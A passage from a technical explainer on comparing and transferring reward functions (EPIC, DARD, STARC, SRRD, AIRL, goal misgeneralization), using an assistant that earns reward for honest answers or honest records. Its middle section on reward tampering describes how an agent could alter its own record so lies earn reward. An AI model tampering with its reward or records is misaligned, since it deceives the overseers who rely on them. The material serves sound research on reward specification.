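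They proposed comparing the two functions directly, with a distance that is zero whenever the differences don't matter. Such a distance is a pseudometric, which means that it is the same in both directions and that going from one reward to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality), but two different rewards can be at distance zero. Because of the triangle inequality, if the true reward is hard to evaluate and an easier stand-in lies within 0.05 of it, then measuring any other reward against the stand-in gives its distance from the true one to within 0.05.

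### EPIC

Their method is called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward with a standard version from which any potential shaping has been removed.
2. **Normalise.** Subtract the average from each standard version and divide by its standard deviation, so that scale no longer matters.
3. **Compare.** Compute the correlation ρ between the results over a sample of transitions, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

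The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The standard version is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

where the user chooses a distribution over states and one over actions, and draws S, S' and A from them independently. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s'. Shaping that raises the potential of s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the change. Raising the potential of s' by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving there, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s' by 1, which the formula multiplies by γ. The last term removes the constant that remains.

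EPIC does not use the transition probabilities. It therefore treats two rewards as identical if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, but it counts successor redistribution as a difference, because redistribution leaves the objective unchanged only for particular transition probabilities.

### The assistant's three rewards under EPIC

On the augmented states, reward A scores the assistant's answer, B pays for the record on arrival in the new state, and C pays for it one step later. Suppose we draw states evenly from the four records (blank, honest, evasive and lie) and actions evenly from the three answers. The average score of an answer is 1.4/3 ≈ 0.467, and the average score of a record is 1.4/4 = 0.35. For a move from x to x' with answer a, the standard versions are:

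| Reward | Original form | EPIC's standard version |
|---|---|---|
| A | R(a) | R(a) − 0.467 |
| B | ρ(x') | ρ(x') − 0.35 |
| C | ρ(x) | 0.9 × (ρ(x') − 0.35) |

Here ρ(x) is the score of record x, not a correlation. For C, every move out of x earns ρ(x), so subtracting the average reward for leaving x cancels the original reward. The remainder comes from the average reward for leaving x' and equals 0.9 times B's standard version. The standard versions of B and C are therefore perfectly correlated, and the distance between B and C is 0.

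The distance between A and B depends on which transitions we sample. If we draw the state, action and next state independently, the answer has no connection with the record that follows it, so the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.707, the same as for two unrelated rewards. If we sample only transitions that can happen, the record always matches the answer. The two standard versions differ by a constant 0.117, which correlation ignores, and the distance is 0.

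An engineer who trusts the recorder should use a distance of 0, because A and B always give the same reward when it works. Someone who doesn't know whether the recorder will work has reason to want a positive distance, since a faulty recorder would make the two rewards differ. But the 0.707 comes from a sample in which the record matches the answer only a quarter of the time, so it doesn't estimate how likely a fault is.

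Gleave and colleagues allow either kind of sampling, and the canonicalisation step can use a different distribution from the comparison step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) say in *STARC* that using different distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results, so they draw everything independently in their own analysis.

### A guarantee for every environment

A distance is most useful if a small value guarantees that little can go wrong. Suppose we train on R₂ when we care about R₁, and find an optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues proved that the return lost by R₁'s measure is at most

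16K × ‖R₁‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ is the overall size of the rewards in R₁. K is larger when the sample neglects transitions that the two optimal policies make. The transition probabilities don't appear, so the guarantee also covers environments that nobody has tested, provided that the sample covers what happens there.

The guarantee can be very loose. If we sample all 48 combinations of the assistant's augmented states and answers evenly, K is 48. If we also take ‖R₁‖₂ to be the root mean square of A's rewards, about 0.62, the formula gives 4,776 × D. No policy can lose more than 10 under A, so the guarantee is informative only when D is below about 0.002.

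Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's formula compares the loss with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the range of achievable returns is tiny. Losing a return of 5 is severe if the best and worst policies differ by 5, but minor if they differ by 5,000.

Two opposed rewards can have a small EPIC distance if they share a large enough term on the assistant's impossible transitions. Let R₁ be A plus 1,000 whenever the new record is false, and let R₂ be −A plus the same term. The shared term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is about 0.001 when we sample independently. With a working recorder, the new record is never false, so no agent receives the 1,000. R₁ then favours honesty while R₂ favours lying, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁. The guarantee still holds, but only because the shared term makes ‖R₁‖₂ about 866.

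A defender of EPIC can reply that the small distance is right for someone who doesn't know the environment. In an environment where the assistant could falsify its records, it would do so under either reward, and the difference between honesty and lying would be tiny compared with the 1,000. EPIC's guarantee has to cover that environment too. The objection is decisive only for a user who knows which environment the agent will face.

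A large EPIC distance also doesn't guarantee a large loss. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could guarantee this for all environments, because in some, actions have no effect and every policy does equally well. Skalse and colleagues go further, proving that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. The rewards in the earlier two-state example, where one gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving and the other swaps these values, are such a pair. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and even sampling, their EPIC distance is 0.36.

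In experiments, EPIC predicted policy performance better than its loose guarantee suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in a simulated maze, where policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two learned rewards were within 0.07 of the true one by EPIC distance, and policies trained on them scored about −5.5. The other two were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their policies scored −27 and −31. In a second maze with the wall moved, the two closer rewards again produced good policies and the other two produced bad ones.

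They also designed a reward to defeat the method. It was correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with samples from random wandering, and even smaller with samples from an expert's behaviour, because neither visited the spot much. A mixture of the two reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40. The policy trained on this reward scored −30.

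### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's independent sampling causes another problem when the reward is a neural network. The network is trained on transitions that happened, and its output for other transitions can be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. EPIC needs a reward for that transition, but the network was never trained on anything like it.

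Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the normalising and comparing steps but changes the standard version:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

In DARD, S' is a state that actually follows s, and S'' is one that actually follows s'. The user must supply a transition model, which can be learned. DARD then compares the rewards on a sample of realistic transitions. For the assistant, the standard versions of A and B both equal the answer's score minus 0.467, and C's is 0.9 times that, so all three distances are 0.

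Wulfe and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. They trained one network on numerical reward labels and another on preferences between behaviours. Policies trained on the first network scored 82 by the true reward, while those trained on the second scored 33. With transitions sampled from random actions, EPIC put the second network closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the first. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second, though the gap is small for such a large difference in performance. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in robotics with very short time steps, because noise in the reward then outweighs the real differences.

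The theory behind DARD is weaker than EPIC's. Wulfe and colleagues proved that shaping does not change the DARD distance, but they gave no bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD's canonicalised reward may not be a shaped version of the original, because its last term depends on s and s' together. It is unclear whether the two rewards rank policies the same way. Canonicalising twice can also give a different result from canonicalising once.

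The last term can also pair a state that follows s with one that follows s', even when no action leads from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state loop where actions have no effect, and two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. DARD gives these rewards a positive distance, although every policy earns zero under both. Their example includes impossible transitions in the comparison step. If the comparison uses only possible ones, as Wulfe and colleagues intended, all the standard rewards in this loop are 0 and the example no longer works. The concern still applies to environments with more choices, where the last term can involve impossible transitions even when the transition from s to s' is possible.

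### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed around the ranking theorem, by which two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution connect them. EPIC and DARD remove only the first two, so STARC's canonicalisation step removes redistribution as well. One way to do this is

C(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

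where π is any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and the average is over the next states that a can really lead to. This is the advantage of action a under π. The reward-balancing normal form described earlier also consists of advantages, but it uses each reward's own optimal policy, while here π must be the same for both rewards.

The second step divides each reward's standard version by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. The user can choose among many measures of size and distance, so STARC is a family of metrics.

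For an assistant that answers at random, the advantages on the augmented states are:

| Answer | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.48 |
| Evasive | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.06 |
| Lie | −0.467 | −0.467 | −0.42 |

They are the same whatever the current record is. Dividing by size removes the factor of 0.9 between C and the others, so the STARC distance is 0 for every pair. This holds for the real dynamics, but if the environment had a faulty recorder, the same calculation would give A and B a distance greater than 0.

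### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d between rewards should have in a given environment. It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

The left side is the drop in return under R₁ when an agent switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ whose return under R₂ is at least as high. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns under R₁. A small distance therefore guarantees that any such switch lowers the return under R₁ by only a small fraction of that gap, whether or not π₂ is optimal.

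The distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂, some change of policy lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂) without lowering J₂. If all policies have the same J₁ and the same J₂, the distance must be 0. A large distance then means that a large loss in J₁ is possible, though training may not cause it.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. EPIC is neither, and DARD is not complete in some environments. Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so another distance with both properties could improve on STARC only by such factors. But the constants depend on the environment, and a distance of 0.1 in one environment can correspond to a different loss in another.

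Skalse and Abate use a standard STARC metric that replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest L₂ norm among all those related to it by shaping and redistribution, then divides it by that norm. The STARC distance is half the L₂ distance between the two results. In the original one-state problem, the first step subtracts the average, so the scores 1, 0.4 and 0 become 0.533, −0.067 and −0.467. Dividing by their norm, 0.712, gives 0.749, −0.094 and −0.656. The second reward swaps the scores for evasion and lying, which swaps the last two numbers. The L₂ distance between the two lists is 0.795, so the STARC distance is about 0.40.

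The table compares several sets of scores with the original 1, 0.4 and 0. The last column gives the largest drop in return, measured by the original scores, that can result from a move that is acceptable under the other scores. The drop is given as a share of the range of returns under the original scores.

| Honest, evasive, lie | Standard STARC distance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.8, 0 | 0 | 0% |
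| 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1, 0, 0.4 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.63 | 94% |
| −1, −0.4, 0 | 1 | 100% |

The worst move for the swapped scores is from a policy that is honest 40% of the time and evasive the rest of the time to one that always lies. Both policies return 4 under the swapped scores, but under the original scores the first returns 6.4 and the second returns 0.

Honesty is the best answer in every row but the last, so perfect training would lose nothing in those rows. The distances measure what could happen if training stops early or honesty becomes unavailable. They also distinguish small disagreements from large ones, which the theorem about unhackable rewards treats alike. Scores of 1, 0.41 and 0 and scores of 1, 0 and 0.9 are both hackable with respect to the original scores, but the first set is less than 0.01 away from the original.

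### Tests of STARC

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair they computed the regret from optimising one reward when the other was the true one, and checked how well various distances correlated with it. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same L₂ measures of size and distance.

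DARD had access to the dynamics and still did little better than EPIC, so knowing the dynamics is apparently not enough. Removing redistribution may not fully explain STARC's advantage either. A version that removed shaping through a value function but left redistribution in place sometimes did as well as STARC, provided it gave impossible transitions no weight. The choice of measures also mattered. Using L₁, which adds absolute values instead of squares, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination of measures reduced EPIC's to 0.052.

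The experiment counted only the regret of optimal policies, so it didn't test the broader guarantee about every approved move. It also used environments small enough for exact calculation. In larger ones, the value function has to be estimated, and a second experiment on the simulated robot arm showed how much this can matter:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
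| True reward plus a lesser second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

These distances range from 0 to 2 because this version doesn't halve them. The first distance should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues think the calculation turned all the noise into positive distance because it adds up absolute values. The order is right, and they argue that this is enough for ranking rewards. It isn't enough for certifying a reward, because a user who measured 0.9 could not tell whether the reward was equivalent to the true one or very different from it.

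### When most transitions are missing

Often the user has only a log of transitions and the rewards they earned. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that such a log usually covers a small part of what EPIC's formula needs. For example, an agent that moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid can make fewer than 400 different transitions, but the grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares.

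EPIC's sample formula adds up the rewards in the sample but divides by the number there would be if every combination were present. From each of the assistant's records, only 3 of the 12 combinations of answer and next record can happen. Their rewards under B total 1.4, so the formula gives 1.4/12, or 0.117, instead of their average, 0.467. Errors like this leave some of the shaping in place. In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped one reward in 1,000 random ways and canonicalised each version. With complete data, the results were identical. The standard deviation of the results was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the underlying reward was only 1.

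Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) builds its averages from states that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

S₁ follows s', S₂ follows s, S₃ is any starting state in the log, S₄ follows S₃, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first three averages serve the same purpose as EPIC's, but they involve four different groups of states, whose potentials no longer cancel. The other four averages remove those potentials. On the assistant's real transitions, the SRRD distance between any two of A, B and C is 0.

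Nyanhongo and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret for SRRD. They also bounded the error from leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's bound on this error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. These are worst-case bounds, and the proof assumes that the log contains nearly all the transitions from each state to its real successors, so SRRD need not do better on every data set.

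SRRD outperformed the other distances in most of its developers' tests, which used each distance to guess which agent had produced a reward function by finding the most similar examples among rewards from known agents. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. On a grid with hand-written rewards, it was right 76% of the time, against 69% for EPIC and 70% for both DARD and plain correlation without canonicalising. The hand-written rewards included deliberate random shaping, which SRRD is built to remove, and its lead was generally smaller on rewards inferred from behaviour.

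They left STARC out of the comparison, arguing that computing value functions defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. That seems too strong, because STARC only needs the value of one fixed policy and doesn't have to search for the best one, although it needs a new value function for each reward.

### Reward distances in use

All these distances require a second reward to compare with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for offline evaluation when a data set includes the true rewards. Data sets outside benchmarks rarely include true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that users without a true reward can still use the distances to group similar rewards learned by different methods, and place more trust in a large group.

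*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies the distances to rewards written by language models. It compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a program trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Further revisions brought smaller and smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly change the weights, and they cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

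A small distance from a benchmark's reference reward doesn't prove that a generated reward is good, because the reference reward may be flawed. One simulated humanoid was supposed to walk or crawl, but simple scripts earned high reference rewards by making it hop backwards or rock in place.

Another method compares how two rewards rank trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a score called TAC, because its tasks are too long and complex for training policies to be practical. Like noiseless comparisons of trajectories, such a score can miss differences that matter when outcomes are uncertain. Shaping can also reorder trajectories that start in different states. Gleave and colleagues found a related fault in a distance based on the correlation between returns. When the starting state is random, shaping both rewards can push that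 distance close to 0 or 1.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) applies STARC's approach outside reward learning, to measure how agent-like a system is. The paper works out the reward that the system's behaviour implies, then canonicalises and normalises that reward as STARC does.

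## When the environment changes

Two rewards that rank all policies the same way in one environment can disagree in the next. Whether they do depends on how the rewards differ and on what changes:

| Difference between the rewards | Same ranking under new dynamics? | Same ranking under a new discount factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| A constant at every step of an endless process | Yes | Yes |
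| Potential shaping | Yes | Not in general |
| Successor redistribution | Not in general | Yes |

Shaping terms cancel along each trajectory, whatever its probability, but only if the agent discounts with the same γ as the terms. Redistribution preserves only average rewards, which depend on the transition probabilities. For example, suppose parcels sent by the courier's fast road arrive on time with probability 0.8. The road is then worth 0.8 whether the courier earns 1 for each on-time parcel or 4 for each late one. If snow cuts that probability to 0.3, the road is worth 0.3 under the first reward and 2.8 under the second. If a slow road is always worth 0.5, only the courier paid for on-time parcels should switch to it.

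Shaping also stops being safe once it is averaged into a reward R(s,a) that depends only on the state and action, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out. In the earlier example, arriving on time had a potential of 5, and the average bonus for taking the fast road was 3.6. After the snow, that average should fall to 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35, but R(s,a) still adds 3.6.

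### A lie recorded as honest

Reward A, which scores the answer, and reward B, which scores the record, agree as long as the record is accurate. Suppose the assistant moves to an environment where the recorder writes "honest" after a lie with probability q, and otherwise works properly. A still gives a lie 0, but B gives it 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so q on average.

The table shows how this changes the return of an assistant that always lies. An assistant that always evades gets 4 under both reward functions, and one that is always honest gets 10. The last column gives the standard STARC distance between the average rewards, treated as scores in the original one-state problem.

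| q | Return for always lying, A | Return for always lying, B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

Once q exceeds 0.4, B ranks lying above evading. Honesty remains the only optimal policy under B until q reaches 1, when lying ties with it. At that point, any small disadvantage to honesty, such as the effort of checking a fact, would make lying the better choice.

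The two rewards therefore have the same optimum for every q below 1, but they rank some policies differently whenever q is above 0. At q = 0.1, an assistant that is honest 35% of the time and lies otherwise gets a return of 3.5 under A and 4.15 under B. Constant evasion gets 4 under both, so A ranks it above the mixed policy and B ranks it below. Reward C, which gives its reward for the record one step later, ranks policies as B does in this environment too.

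### Tampering with the record

An assistant that can alter its own record can raise q itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward reward tampering. The agent may tamper with the program that computes the reward or with the information that program receives, which here is the record. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts tampering with reward gaming, where an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. Correcting the function can in principle stop gaming but not tampering, which bypasses even a correct function.

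Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentive with diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Under B, the path runs from the answer to the record and from the record to the reward, so altering the record may increase the reward. Under A, an arrow runs directly from the answer to the reward, and the record isn't on the path. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

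In 2019, Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents couldn't tamper seriously, and expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. Their method for ruling out incentives to tamper doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

The advantage of A is smaller in practice than in the diagram, because a program that computes A also has to find out what the assistant answered. If it reads the answer from a log that the assistant can edit, it computes B instead. It does better if it generated the answer itself and still holds a copy that the assistant can't reach.

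### When the action score misleads

A change in the environment can also make the action score the wrong one. Suppose a shop's assistant earns 1 for telling customers "We close at six", and the shop then starts closing at five. The sentence is now false but still earns 1. Copying the action score into a record doesn't help if the record shows only which sentence the assistant gave. The reward would have to depend on the sentence's effect, such as whether customers arrive while the shop is open.

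New actions cause a similar problem. If the assistant becomes able to send customers a link to the current timetable, the action-scored reward has no entry for that action, and a program that sets missing entries to 0 scores it the same as a lie. A reward based on whether customers are correctly informed needs no new entry.

A reward for the right sentence and a reward for informed customers may have agreed every time in the old environment. Which one is right in the new environment depends on what the designer wanted, and we can't determine that from the old data.

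### How wrong a transferred reward can be

A reward inferred in one environment can give arbitrarily bad results when used in another. Skalse and colleagues proved this for any data source that redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. Whatever the true reward is, one can choose any average reward for each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, and some other reward will produce those averages in the new environment while fitting the old data as well as the true reward does.

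The change in probabilities can be tiny. Suppose the courier's chance of arriving on time falls from 0.8 to 0.79. Paying 1 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one averages 0.8 before the change and 0.79 after it. Paying 21 for a parcel on time and −80 for a late one also averages 0.8 before the change, but −0.21 after it. In general, the new average is

0.8 − 0.01g

where g is the gap between the reward for a parcel on time and the reward for a late one. The old data say nothing about g, so it can be large enough to outweigh any small change in the odds.

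Skalse and Abate proved a version in terms of STARC distance. Whatever the true reward is, there are two rewards that fit the old behaviour but are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment, the largest distance possible. They illustrated this with a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

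One reward that fits the description gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of its diagonal neighbours, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, trying to move right earns 1 on average, trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent that moves right always lands on the square directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

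Changing the discount factor has the same effect when the reward functions differ by shaping. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose the direct route is worth 5 and the detour 0, and shaping adds 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, because the later loss is discounted to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. At γ = 0.89 the agent gains 900 and loses only 890, so the detour is worth 10 and beats the direct route.

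This can happen whenever the agent's actions affect where it goes, though the link between B and C still holds when the discount factor changes.

### Would a real learner choose such a reward?

These theorems show that bad rewards can fit the data, but not that a learning program will pick one. Real programs have inductive biases, meaning they tend to select some explanations over others that fit equally well. A program biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 21 and −80 for the courier over 1 and 0. Skalse and Abate accept that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner is biased toward simple rewards, the learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability. This requires the simple rewards that fit the data to agree in the new environment as well.

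A bias toward simple rewards excludes extreme ones, but it doesn't help much when two natural descriptions of a goal have always coincided. For example, a reward of 0.8 for taking the fast road is at least as simple as a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered on time, but it fails when it snows. Similarly, a reward for honest records is about as simple as one for honest answers.

Limiting the size of the rewards gives a guarantee for small changes. If the courier's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, then g is at most 2, and the fast road's average can't move by more than 0.02. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for bounded action-scored rewards and experts who choose somewhat randomly. If the dynamics change slightly, optimizing a reward learned from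 one such expert loses only a little return.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because STARC measures the loss as a share of the range of possible returns. An error of 0.02 is negligible if the courier's options differ by 1, but it can reverse the choice if they differ by 0.01.

### Learning a reward on states alone

Fu and colleagues tried to make learned rewards transferable by letting them depend only on the current state. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. The first network contains a formula for the reward:

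g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The part with h is a shaping term, which absorbs whatever depends on the old dynamics. The learner then keeps g and discards h.

The argument for this assumes that the true reward, r, also depends only on the state. If another state-scored reward r' explains the same behaviour, then for some function f

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(S')] − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to the same average value of f. If each action has only one possible outcome, all the states that can follow s have the same f. Fu and colleagues also require decomposability, which means that a chain of states connects any two states, and each neighboring pair in the chain can follow the same state. Then f is constant, and r' is r plus a constant.

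When outcomes are random, decomposability isn't enough. Suppose a machine has two states and two buttons, and each button sends it to either state with equal probability. The two states are linked, but nobody could tell from a person's choice of button which state they like. The learner needs every non-constant function f to have different averages after different actions in at least one state.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find decomposability too idealised, and note that several later studies got poor transfer from AIRL. For discount factors close to 1, they propose testing instead whether the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, minus the identity matrix, has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. They present this condition as necessary and sufficient, but the machine with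 two buttons passes it, so it can't be sufficient. They also blame unstable training for much of the poor transfer, and report better results with different learning algorithms in the old and new environments.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, restricting the reward to states helped a great deal. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. Rewards learned on states and actions encouraged it to repeat its old route, which the wall now blocked, and the agent reached the goal consistently only with AIRL's state-only reward. In another, a four-legged robot had learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. Training it on AIRL's state-only reward gave an average score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing a policy that imitated the original robot.

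When the environment stayed the same, restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered performance. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

It can also produce the wrong reward if the true one scores actions. Suppose the assistant's true reward is A, and a learner looks for a state-scored reward on the augmented states. The learner can explain the assistant's behaviour perfectly with reward C divided by 0.9, which gives 1.11 for a current record of honesty, 0.44 for evasion and 0 for a lie. If the assistant moves to the environment with the faulty recorder, the learned reward ranks lying above evading once q exceeds 0.4, although the true reward never does.

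### How different the environments must be

Watching experts in two environments can identify a reward without assuming that it depends only on the state, provided that the environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues' rank test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether they do, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this answer can be misleading when data are limited. In their example, experts earn a reward of 1 in one of two states. Actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. The reward is identifiable according to the rank test, but the experts' behaviour is also nearly optimal for the reversed reward. A learner that settled on the reversed reward would fall about 4.8 short of the best possible return in a third environment, where actions control the state.

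Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that can't be identified from its expert's behaviour, and these sets are like planes that meet at some angle. A larger angle makes an error in the learned reward less likely to go undetected in both experts' behaviour, so the guarantee on transfer is stronger. They tested this on a grid with wind blowing north for one expert and east for the other. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned rewards then worked better both when the wind blew south and in a grid where the actions' effects were swapped.

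In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes experts. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the ones that should reduce its uncertainty most. This substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a transferable reward. The method still needs experts in environments that differ in relevant ways, and it can choose only from the environments available.

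### Goals that coincide during training

Agents can have the same problem even when the reward is known and correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end had agreed throughout training, just as A and B agree while the recorder works.

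The same pattern appeared with other pairs of goals. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Others trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where they earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When keys later outnumbered chests, these agents collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their rewards.

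Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with an agent that trained only on coins at the right-hand end but kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. This gave it an advantage over the agents in the original experiment, which never saw the test levels before the test.

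The same remedy could work for the assistant if its designer included some training episodes with a faulty recorder. Rewarding those episodes with A would teach the assistant that the answer matters and the record doesn't, while rewarding them with B would teach it that a lie can earn reward when the record doesn't show it. The designer therefore has to decide whether A or B is the real objective before adding these episodes.

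## Why equivalent rewards can train differently

Two reward functions can rank every policy the same way and still lead a learning program to different behaviour. The program tries actions and adjusts its estimates as it collects rewards one at a time, rather than comparing whole policies, and it can get stuck on a poor policy.

Q-learning, a standard method, shows how this happens. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

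Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the next action a', and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.5, all the assistant's estimates start at 0, and it always gives the answer with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. If its first answer is evasive, the estimate for evasion rises to 0.2. The other two estimates are still 0, so the assistant keeps evading and never tries anything else.

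Subtracting 1 from each score gives 0, −0.6 and −1 and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The first evasion now lowers the estimate for evasion to −0.3, so the assistant tries another answer. If it lies, the estimate for lying falls to −0.5. An honest answer earns 0 and leaves the estimate for honesty at 0, so the assistant is honest from then on. Under the original scores, an assistant that sometimes answered at random would eventually discover honesty too, but only when a random answer happened to be honest.

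### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Subtracting 1 from each score is potential shaping with a potential of 10. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping has exactly the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values.

The proof compares two learners. One starts from Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaped reward. The other starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives the original reward. Both go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. Let Δ(s,a) be the total change so far in an entry of the table, and assume that it has been the same for both learners, as it is at the start, when it is zero. On the next experience, the error in the shaped learner's estimate is

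r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s',a') + Δ(s',a')] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the error in the unshaped learner's estimate is

r + γ max[Q₀(s',a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s',a')] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

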